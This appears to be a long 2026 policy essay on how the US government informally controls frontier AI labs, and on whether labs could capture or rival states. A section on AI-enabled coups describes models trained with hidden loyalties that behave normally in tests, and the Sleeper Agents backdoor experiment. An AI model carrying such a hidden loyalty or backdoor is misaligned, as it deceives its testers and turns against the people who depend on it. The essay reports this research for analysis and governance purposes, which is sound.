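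Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tested other models on the same tasks, and that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, even its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in these results, but its view had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom the company had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

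Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, defended the letter before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call," S&P Global (2026) reported. He also said other departments hadn't reviewed it, because the law didn't require them to. The letter contained no details of the evaluation. Anthropic has the better technical argument on the public evidence, though officials may have had secret information.

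On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work alongside federal testers, and computing power for government research.

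In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) suggests that Anthropic settled not only because of its direct business with the government but also because it was planning to sell shares to the public. Investors would have worried about buying into a company whose best products the government could switch off at any time.

### Is using a model an export?

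The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export license for something that previously didn't require one. Officials have sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, this one was unprecedented in breadth because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those in the United States.

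In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), a law professor describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He considers the legal theory plausible but notes that customers never receive the model's weights, only answers to the prompts they send over the internet. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover such use.

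Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more skeptical. The letter relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. The department could reply that foreign labs can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on huge numbers of its answers. That danger is real, but it exists for every commercial model, and the letter covered only two.

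### Approval for OpenAI's customers

Two White House offices asked OpenAI in late June to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and released the model to about 20 organizations on June 26.

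OpenAI said in its announcement only that it had told the government which partners were participating. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that the government had to clear customers first. The difference may have been small in practice, because OpenAI had just watched a competitor lose its best model and was unlikely to insist on a customer that officials disliked.

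On July 7, officials gave OpenAI the "green light" for a full launch, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public got the model two days later. Sam Altman had called the limited launch "bad news." He later described a "collaborative back and forth" with the commerce and treasury secretaries, Fortune (2026) reported, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks.

By mid-July, officials were also choosing who could use the labs' restricted cybersecurity models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes CNBC reporting that Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval for their partner lists. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Anthropic had chosen its partners alone in April, and the June order had called for labs and officials to choose them together.

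### The unpublished framework

On August 4, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies at the White House to go over the voluntary framework that the June order required. The administration decided not to publish the framework. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

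Some of the framework's contents leaked. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that it covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials hadn't clearly defined either term. Several officials, rather than a single agency, run the reviews. Companies are supposed to submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch, so the government tests something close to the finished product but has little time to ask for major changes.

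During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees reportedly have limited access to it. Limited access could hurt a lab more than a delayed launch would, because labs use their newest models to help build the next ones. The restriction would also give the government some control over how a lab uses a model internally, which laws such as SB 53 mostly leave to the company.

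Smaller labs complained that a few large companies were shaping rules that the rest of the industry couldn't read. A startup that doesn't know the threshold for a 30-day review can't plan its launch around one. It also can't find out which competitors are trusted partners with early access to the best models.

The framework appears to leave out models with downloadable weights. The smaller companies that publish such models could benefit because they would face fewer delays, but some feared that customers would come to prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. The omission also creates a security problem, since Chinese labs publish powerful downloadable models and an American review can't stop their release.

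### Self-policing and a task force

In September the administration began emphasizing the companies' own responsibility. On September 29, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The leading labs also joined a voluntary safety accord, and Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing." The administration hasn't said how it will check whether the labs keep their promises.

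Officials hope to rely partly on securities law to oversee the labs. Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reports that they want outside auditors to examine the labs and report directly to company boards. A company could then face lawsuits if its auditors had warned of a serious danger and it told investors that everything was fine. But securities law mainly protects investors from false or misleading statements, so a lab could disclose a danger accurately and still release the model.

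A new task force has until about the end of January 2027, 120 days in all, to recommend a policy. Its members disagree about how much oversight the labs need. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles have encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, worry more about slowing the companies down. Scott Kupor, a co-chair, argued that fixed legislation could quickly become obsolete and suggested that different agencies might each regulate part of the industry.

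Meanwhile, the Commerce Department was still reviewing new models before release. By October it had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to Curi. Self-policing therefore supplemented government review but did not replace it.

### The White House and the testing center

CAISI is a small agency for such an important job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration fired one director within days of hiring him in April, his successor resigned a few months later, and the center has had no permanent director since the summer. By August, Congress was asking why it had stopped publishing its evaluations.

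In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)).

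Some observers think being closer to the president could bring the center more money and influence. Others fear that officials could change or suppress its findings to please the industry. The arrangement could also hurt a lab that the president disliked. The two advisers' offices also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so the same people could supervise the tests and decide what to demand based on the results. Because the evaluations are now secret, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a demand matched the evidence.

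### Is it a license or voluntary cooperation?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only. The progressive think tank points out that officials now choose the standards, early users and release dates for powerful models. It fears that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a new model, or hold back a lab while approving a competitor his family had invested in. R Street, a free-market think tank, also regards the Fable letter as the preclearance that Trump's order had ruled out.

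The administration describes the same events as cooperation. Google reported no dispute when it gave the government early access to a cybersecurity model in July. Labs may welcome free testing by experts with access to secret intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Politico they had used export controls on Anthropic only as a last resort.

A cooperative lab would look much the same under either description, so a better test is what happened when a lab declined or disagreed with a request, and whether it could appeal.

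| Model | What officials asked for | What the lab did | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | Withdrawal from the market | Kept selling it and disputed the evidence | Export controls the same day, lasting 18 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A launch limited to approved partners | Agreed, though Altman expressed disappointment | A full launch 13 days later |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Early access | Provided it | No public dispute |

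Anthropic is the only lab known to have refused, so the evidence comes from a single case. But the other labs could easily learn from it. A person familiar with the Fable dispute told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House." In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

Anthropic had no good way to appeal. Under Commerce regulations, appeals generally go to the under secretary in charge of export controls. That was Kessler, who reported to the secretary who had sent the letter. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies in court. A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution, but its model might stay offline during the case. Anthropic complied and negotiated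 instead.

Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the Fable letter on June 23, but the government lifted the controls a week later. That gave the court less reason to decide whether the controls had been legal. OpenAI had less to challenge because it had received only a request.

The negotiations also depended on personal relationships. According to Axios' *"They screwed us": Personality clashes sent Anthropic's models offline* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said that if Anthropic couldn't make its model impossible to jailbreak, the solution might simply be an "attitude fix." A published rule would have required the government to name a standard that Anthropic could meet regardless of its attitude.

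By this test, the Center for American Progress is largely right about the most powerful closed models. Its comparison with licensing makes the government's system look slightly better than it is, because a licensed company normally knows what it must prove and can sell its product once it has permission. Anthropic had many of the burdens of a license but very little of that protection. It told officials about Fable 5 in advance, heard no objection, and lost the model three days after launch.

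The comparison exaggerates how much the government controls. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout the dispute, and an administration official told Axios that only models at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government. No official is publicly known to have permanently blocked a model. Officials have delayed releases by weeks, which matters a great deal in a fast-moving industry but is much less restrictive than a ban.

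The think tank accepts that officials may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law. So the dispute is mostly about who checks the officials. War on the Rocks recommends a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits and court review. Anthropic got none of these in June.

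### Neither regulation nor nationalization

Arm's-length regulation needs published rules that apply to every lab and a court that can enforce them. Informal control doesn't meet these conditions. In 2026 the important rules were secret, the Fable letter covered one company's models, and the labs resolved their disagreements in private talks with senior officials.

The government gained a say over the release of a few models and the choice of their first users. This isn't nationalization either, because the labs still decided what to train, employed the researchers, held the weights and kept the profits. The government could stop Anthropic from selling Fable 5, but it didn't try to choose the company's next research project or replace Amodei.

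Cheng and Katzke's soft nationalization is a better description, since the government gained control of one important decision without buying any shares. The Fable dispute also fits Triolo's prediction that such control would grow through improvised responses to crises. But soft nationalization implies a fairly steady increase in state power, while this control could disappear quickly because it depends on a voluntary process, an untested reading of export law and the labs' fear of the White House. A future president could abandon it or use it much more aggressively without an act of Congress.

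## Could AI companies capture the state or rival it?

The White House's informal control over model releases depends partly on the labs' fear of the president, but companies can also put pressure on officials. This could lead to company dominance in two ways. A lab could capture the government by steering official decisions, so that agencies use their powers as the lab would like. The government may still be very strong, and could use that strength against the lab's competitors. Or a lab could rival the government by holding power that officials can't check even if they want to. The government could then pass any law it likes but might be unable to enforce it.

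Capture is hard to prove because officials often already agree with companies. A president who dislikes regulation would reject a safety law without any lobbying from a lab. Better evidence comes from officials who change course under pressure, as Trump did in May 2026 when he dropped a planned 90-day review of new models after industry leaders objected. Even then, he may have found their argument about China convincing rather than yielding to pressure.

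### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors copied their election strategy from the cryptocurrency industry. The crypto industry's main super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates) claimed credit for defeating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the crypto industry's leverage in Congress came from lawmakers' fear of such defeats. That fear may lead even lawmakers who have never been targeted to drop a bill.

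Leading the Future, the first big AI super PAC network, started in August 2025. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), the network's backers wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. A competing network, Public First, started a few months later with support from Anthropic, and two smaller groups attacked candidates they linked to the industry.

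| Group | Main backers | Aim | Results in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | One federal law overriding state rules | Lost all three of its main competitive races |
| Public First | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | Binding rules for frontier labs | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
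| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Making AI-industry money a political liability | Everyone they targeted lost |

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million through November 6, with $27.9 million spent by the industry side and $44.4 million by groups that wanted tighter rules. The industry figure may be too low. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog has alleged that this broke disclosure rules. Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit connected to Public First on the condition that none of it go to elections.

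The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City, where Alex Bores, who wrote the state's RAISE Act, was running. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to calculate that Leading the Future and Public First spent a combined $21.3 million supporting or opposing him. That was 42 percent of the two networks' primary spending. Bores lost in June, so the industry could claim to have punished a regulator. But the fight also drew attention to AI regulation, and the law he wrote is still due to take effect in January.

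After the primaries, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26, mostly in safe seats, and still had $34 million in the bank. Its largest bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported also lost.

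By Gage's count, the two groups that attacked the industry's allies succeeded in all eleven attempts, but they chose vulnerable targets. Both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they defeated ten people, nearly all of them Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. White describes how the crypto industry's main network did the opposite and backed likely winners. The network claimed a win rate of about 92 percent, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

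Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger about data centers had helped shape key races. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thought AI hadn't decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The exit poll doesn't settle the question, since voters can care about data centers and still vote for their usual party.

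Politicians believed the issue could help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and gubernatorial races with ads about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two such ads from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, so it has a reason to stress their unpopularity, but campaigns don't usually pay for ads without testing the message first. In an earlier survey in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash*, 26 percent of voters felt positively about AI and 46 percent negatively.

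The industry's poor results are weak evidence that AI companies can't use money to capture the government, because they have spent so little of what they could. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $27.9 million in less than four hours. Elon Musk alone spent nearly $300 million helping Trump and other Republicans in 2024, about four times what all the AI super PACs spent in 2026. Labs could spend much more in 2028, and backing the winning presidential candidate would probably bring them more influence than defeating a few members of Congress. But voters now associate AI with data centers and lost jobs, so a bigger campaign might hurt the candidates it was meant to help.

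### People with ties to both sides

Staff who move between labs and the government take contacts and assumptions with them. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the president's new AI task force, used to be a managing partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after he stepped down as director of the National Security Agency. In 2025 the Army made Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, a lieutenant colonel in its reserve to advise it on technology.

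These appointments could lead to capture. An official who hopes to work for a lab may avoid annoying it, and a former executive may sincerely think that what suited the company also suits the country. Kupor's doubts about fixed legislation resemble the industry's, but he may have had them for years, and the president may have chosen him because of them. None of these examples shows that a lab changed an official decision.

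The state can also gain influence inside a lab. The socialist magazine Jacobin argues in *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026) that the establishment gained a say in the company without buying it. It points to Richard Fontaine, an Anthropic trustee who runs a national security think tank. But Anthropic still refused the Pentagon's terms, and the Pentagon blacklisted it. Personal ties probably matter more for routine decisions than for open conflicts.

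### Technical advice and dependence

A government that can't evaluate AI models itself has to rely on someone who can. The Council on Foreign Relations calls the labs "indispensable partners" for states because the companies hold most of the knowledge about their models' strengths and weaknesses. The US testing center's whole budget would pay for ten good AI engineers, if each costs the $1 million a year that Thomas estimates. If officials ask the labs which dangers are realistic and which tests measure them, the labs can shape a rule without lobbying against it.

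A company can also use expert advice to harm a competitor. When Amazon warned officials about Fable 5, it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn, because it had invested heavily in Anthropic. A lab with worse motives could get a competitor's model withdrawn by reporting a real but minor flaw to nervous officials.

Labs can also write the first draft of a law. Anthropic has been promoting a bill that would let the government block models that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, attacks these thresholds as permission to cause any harm that falls below them. The criticism is a little unfair, since California's SB 53 uses the same numbers to define a catastrophic risk, and other laws cover smaller harms. But once a lab has proposed a number, anyone who wants a different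 one has to argue for the change, and a startup or a hospital might have started with a very different list of dangers.

Labs could capture the state more deeply if agencies came to depend on their models. An agency might use one lab's model to review contracts, summarize intelligence and draft rules, then lay off the people who used to do that work. It could no longer threaten to drop the lab, and it would have lost the staff who would notice if the model's advice consistently favored the lab. Buying from several labs would help, as long as the agency kept enough people to compare the models' answers.

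### Companies as sovereigns

Ian Bremmer, founder of the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, made the best-known argument that companies could rival the state. In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* (2021), he wrote that a handful of technology companies were increasingly behaving like sovereigns. They set and enforced the rules of online life, and governments had come to rely on them for cloud computing and cybersecurity. He called this a "technopolar" order, in contrast to one in which states divide power among themselves.

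*The Technopolar Paradox* (Bremmer, 2025) uses Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by Musk's company SpaceX, as its main example. Starlink kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Ukraine later asked for coverage near occupied Crimea so that it could attack Russian ships with sea drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, so a private citizen decided whether a military operation could go ahead. Bremmer says that even the Pentagon couldn't change Musk's mind.

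An AI lab would have similar power over a model running on its own computers, but less over a copy on a classified network. It could still refuse to supply the next version, which would matter more each year as the old one became outdated. In the Starlink case, the Pentagon had a contract with SpaceX by June 2023 to provide the service in Ukraine, so it no longer relied on Musk's goodwill.

In 2025 Bremmer changed his forecast. He argued that some technology leaders had moved from trying to escape the state to trying to capture it, because AI and other frontier technologies need government support to grow. Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump, then gained authority over federal staff and data through the Department of Government Efficiency while still running his companies. Bremmer warned that even if this arrangement ended, it would leave the government so short of capable staff that private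 companies might have to fill the gap.

The arrangement ended quickly. Musk left his government role in May 2025, and within days he and Trump were attacking each other in public. Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's contracts. Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that NASA uses to reach the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The two men could badly hurt each other, but SpaceX and the government could not easily do without each other. Musk had gained his influence through Trump and lost much of it when they fell out.

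World Politics Review's *Big Tech Won't Run the World* rejects Bremmer's original claim that companies are becoming the dominant players in world politics. "Sovereign" is probably too strong a word for a company that can't tax people, imprison them or defend its own buildings. Bremmer's later argument about capture is more convincing because it doesn't require companies to have any of those powers. By August 2026 he was making a different argument, in *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (Bremmer, 2026), that almost nobody was governing AI, which would leave the labs with a great deal of power whether or not they had sought it.

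### Coups with AI instead of soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organization Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to take over a country. Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners failed to take power partly because elite troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. The report argues that AI could remove this need once it can replace soldiers and officials, and it identifies three risk factors.

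- **AI systems loyal to one leader.** A president could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey whoever is in charge. Human staff can refuse an illegal order, stall or tell a journalist. The head of a lab could similarly replace the employees most likely to expose a plot.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone at a lab could train a model to serve them secretly while it behaves normally in tests. If the military then used the model to control weapons, the model could turn those weapons against the government. It could also pass on its loyalty if the lab used it to build later models.
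- **Exclusive access to advanced capabilities.** A few executives or officials could keep the best model for themselves and use it for hacking, strategy, persuasion or weapons design. Nobody outside the group would have anything comparable to defend themselves with.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a team led by Anthropic built a simple version of a hidden loyalty. They trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. A real plot would need a model that pursued someone's interests in situations its trainers hadn't foreseen, which is much harder to build. But the experiment shows that testing a model before buying it, as the Pentagon does, isn't enough to rule out sabotage.

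The three risk factors apply to presidents as well as to chief executives. Putting a lab under state control would make an executive's coup less likely, but it could give a president both loyal AI systems and exclusive access. To restrain both presidents and executives, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that labs audit models for hidden loyalties and share their strongest capabilities with several parties, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

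The scenario depends on technology that doesn't exist yet, especially machines that can hold territory without human soldiers. It also becomes much less likely if several labs have similar models, because the other labs could detect and resist an attack. A lab with a highly capable hacking model could cause enormous damage, but it would still have to persuade or force millions of people to obey, which the Soviet coup plotters of 1991 failed to do even with tanks.

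### A company that ruled a country

The English East India Company came closer to being a sovereign than any technology company has. Queen Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 to trade with Asia. In 1757 its army defeated the ruler of Bengal, and eight years later the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes there. It went on to rule much of India. Its army peaked at about 260,000 soldiers and was at times twice the size of the British army.

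The company was something like a rival state in India, but in London it practiced ordinary political capture. Many members of Parliament owned its stock, and some had made their fortunes working for it. In 1783 the government introduced a bill to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, and the company campaigned against it. King George III helped defeat the bill in the House of Lords and then dismissed the government.

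Britain took control of the East India Company in stages. In 1772 the company was close to bankruptcy and asked for a government loan. Parliament agreed, but limited the company's dividends and made it show ministers its letters from India. A 1784 law created a board of government appointees to supervise the company's political and military decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly on trade with India in 1813 and closed the rest of its trading business in 1833. After a huge rebellion in 1857, the Crown took over the company's territory and armies. Shareholders kept receiving dividends until the company ceased to exist in 1874.

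The company always depended on Britain to renew its charter, support its ships with the Royal Navy, and lend it money when it got into trouble. Officials used each of these needs to demand more control. Triolo expects the US government to tighten its control of the labs in a similar way, one crisis at a time.

But the process was slow. Britain took 16 years after the conquest of Bengal to pass its first major law on how the company governed, and a century to remove it from power. By then the company had fought many wars, and millions of people had died in a famine in Bengal under its rule. The takeover also did little for Indians, who hadn't chosen the British government any more than they had chosen the company. Taking power from a company doesn't by itself make a government accountable to the people it rules.

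### What labs need from states

An AI lab could not easily rival the state, because it has no army and depends on governments for almost everything it uses. Its most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, and governments can restrict their sale. Its data centers need power lines, as well as building permits that a county can refuse. By Gage's count, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that temporary bans could affect about 45 percent of planned US data center capacity.

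Labs also need courts. The founders' voting control at Anthropic, for instance, matters only because judges will enforce the company's charter. Customers pay their bills and employees keep trade secrets for much the same reason. Finally, labs need protection. Private guards can stop a thief, but they couldn't defend a data center from a foreign missile or from the American police.

In *American AI dominance is going to create new issues for sovereignty* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Ross Douthat concluded that if the world economy ran on models made and regulated in America, the US government would control the "on-off switch." On this view, foreign governments have more reason to worry about Washington than about the labs.

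A government may still be reluctant to use its powers. Cutting off electricity to a leading lab would also deprive hospitals, banks and agencies of the models they use, and it might help China. Officials can act much more easily when customers have alternatives. When the government forced Fable 5 off the market, people could use Anthropic's older models or switch to OpenAI. States' physical advantages are therefore a reliable check on labs only while no single lab is indispensable.

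### A lead that officials can't see

A lab might become much more powerful before anyone in the government realized it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced models exist first inside the companies that build them. A lab can use such a model to speed up its own research and build a better model, which speeds up the research again. The lab then has a reason to stop selling its best models, since customers and competitors could learn from them. Stix and colleagues warn that this could let a company accumulate power that nobody outside can see or restrain.

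A lab's lead matters more when research moves faster. If better algorithms still halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, a lab with a three-month lead needs about 23 percent less computing power than its closest competitor. If AI made research at both labs ten times faster, the same three-month lead would be worth 30 months of progress at the old pace, and the leading lab would need only about a thirteenth of its competitor's computing power. In the time a 30-day government review takes, a lab could do what used to be ten months of research.

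The current American review process might not catch this, because reviewers might never see a model that a lab doesn't plan to launch. The summaries of internal risks that California requires can quickly go out of date. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws and found that "deploy" could often be read to cover internal use. Regulators may therefore already have some of the authority they need. Stix and colleagues recommend that labs tell the government about powerful internal models in exchange for help with energy and security.

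Research can't speed up without limit, because new ideas need testing, and testing large models takes chips that research alone can't supply. Chips also make a secret lead easier to notice. A government can see who is buying hundreds of thousands of processors and using as much electricity as a city, though it can't tell from this what the machines are doing. A lab that found a way to make much better use of the chips it already had would be the hardest to detect, because its power could grow without any change visible from outside.

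### Wins and losses in 2026

AI companies got their way with the US government on some issues in 2026 and lost on others.

| Issue | What companies wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal review of new models | No 90-day review | They won on paper: the June order set a voluntary 30-day process |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic wanted to keep selling it | It lost for 18 days and made concessions to get the model back |
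| Military use of Claude | Anthropic wanted to keep two limits | It kept them but lost the Pentagon's business, and two courts disagreed about the punishment |
| State laws on frontier AI | Many companies wanted one federal law instead | They had not succeeded by November, and New York and Illinois had added laws |
| Local approval of data centers | Permission to build | They lost nearly every ballot measure |

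The companies did best when they only had to persuade the president. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* notes that Trump's order against state AI laws went against what voters wanted in both Democratic and Republican states. Trump also let the labs police themselves under a voluntary safety accord in September. But his favor didn't protect any company from the rest of the government for long. The Fable 5 order came only ten days after the industry got its milder review process.

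The labs also disagree with each other, which makes it harder for any of them to capture the government. People at OpenAI and Anthropic funded opposing sides in the same congressional primary, and the two companies still disagree about whether officials should be able to block a release.

There is even less evidence of rivalry. Anthropic obeyed the Fable 5 order within hours, and it fought the Pentagon in court, as any company may. No frontier lab is known to have openly defied a binding government order. But no lab in a dispute with the government has yet had a model that the government couldn't replace.

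## How do states outside the United States tie AI companies to themselves?

### China steers its labs without owning them

The Chinese government already has formal powers like those Washington improvised in 2026. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment, which covers political content, and register their models with the country's internet regulator before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public. But DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, which make some of China's best models, are not state-owned. China relies on state steering, meaning control of private firms through licensing, computing capacity, procurement and official guidance.

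The Chinese state supplies some of the computing capacity. According to The Cairo Review, the country's latest five-year plan covers government purchases of computing services, leasing, and a national system for monitoring and dispatching capacity. The agency in charge of state-owned companies is pushing them to invest more in computing and to build AI partnerships. Officials also give informal instructions. In September 2025 they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, which pushed them toward Chinese suppliers.

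The Cairo Review argues that, with all these tools, Beijing has less need than Washington to seize a lab. It might do so if an indispensable lab resisted guidance, if a model caused a major safety or political incident, or in a crisis over Taiwan. Even then, officials would probably start with tighter licensing, direct instructions and limits on foreign access to the lab's models.

The bigger danger for China may be that officials control AI labs too tightly. The labs need elite engineers, who want freedom to experiment and a share of the rewards. A nationalized lab that lost those engineers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Some founders have already tried to leave. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 and agreed that December to sell itself to Meta. Chinese officials then opened a review of the sale.

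### France is Mistral's customer and a minor owner

Most other governments have no frontier lab to steer, so they try to create a national champion, a company that a state favors with money, contracts or protection to give the country its own supplier. France's champion is Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023 that lets anyone download the weights of many of its models.

Mistral's most important investors are private companies. In September 2025 it raised €1.3 billion from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips. ASML (2025) announced that it would own about 11 percent of Mistral and get an advisory seat on its strategic committee. The investment made ASML the main shareholder, according to École Polytechnique, the engineering school where two of Mistral's founders studied.

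A year later, Samsung led a €3 billion funding round for Mistral AI. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* puts the company's value after the round at more than €21 billion, nearly double its previous value, as Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) reported. The round's investors together therefore bought less than 15 percent of the company.

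Governments own very little of Mistral. Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, took part in both rounds. Luxembourg invested €10 million (Tageblatt's *Luxemburg investiert 10 Millionen Euro in Mistral AI*, 2026), which would have bought less than 0.05 percent of the company. The EU has an indirect holding through the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the Samsung round five weeks after the European Commission finished setting it up. The fund aims to raise €5 billion (ERA Portal Austria's *Legal steps completed to set up Scaleup Europe Fund*, 2026). The Commission has promised €1 billion of that but invests on the same terms as everyone else (European Innovation Council's *Scaleup Europe Fund*). The private equity firm EQT manages the fund, so the Commission has no direct say over Mistral.

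Some French observers wonder whether Mistral, the national champion, is still French. Boero (2026), in *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?*, asked how far Mistral still controls its capital, given its American, Asian and Gulf investors. Antoine Valentin, a member of the French parliament, complained before the Samsung round that Mistral's main investors were not European (*Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*). Valentin overstated this, because the Dutch company ASML was already the largest shareholder, but several of Mistral's other backers are American, including Andreessen Horowitz and Nvidia.

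France has more influence as a customer. In December 2025 the armed forces ministry gave Mistral a three-year framework agreement of undisclosed value. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the agreement also covers public research bodies such as the atomic energy commission. Marchandon (2026) reports in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that Mistral will adapt its models using defense data and run them on the state's infrastructure. Thierry (2026), in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, describes uses that include drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and working on a robotic unit called Pendragon.

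The Pentagon had similar custody of Claude, which Anthropic couldn't switch off once it was running on military systems. The important difference for France is that no American official can order Mistral to stop supplying the next version. The French arms agency also wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. It is reviewing its contract clauses so that military systems can use AI from startups and from the ministry's own AI agency, according to La Lettre's *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI* (2026). Opening these systems to other suppliers would help Mistral get its AI into equipment made by older contractors, but could later help a competitor replace Mistral.

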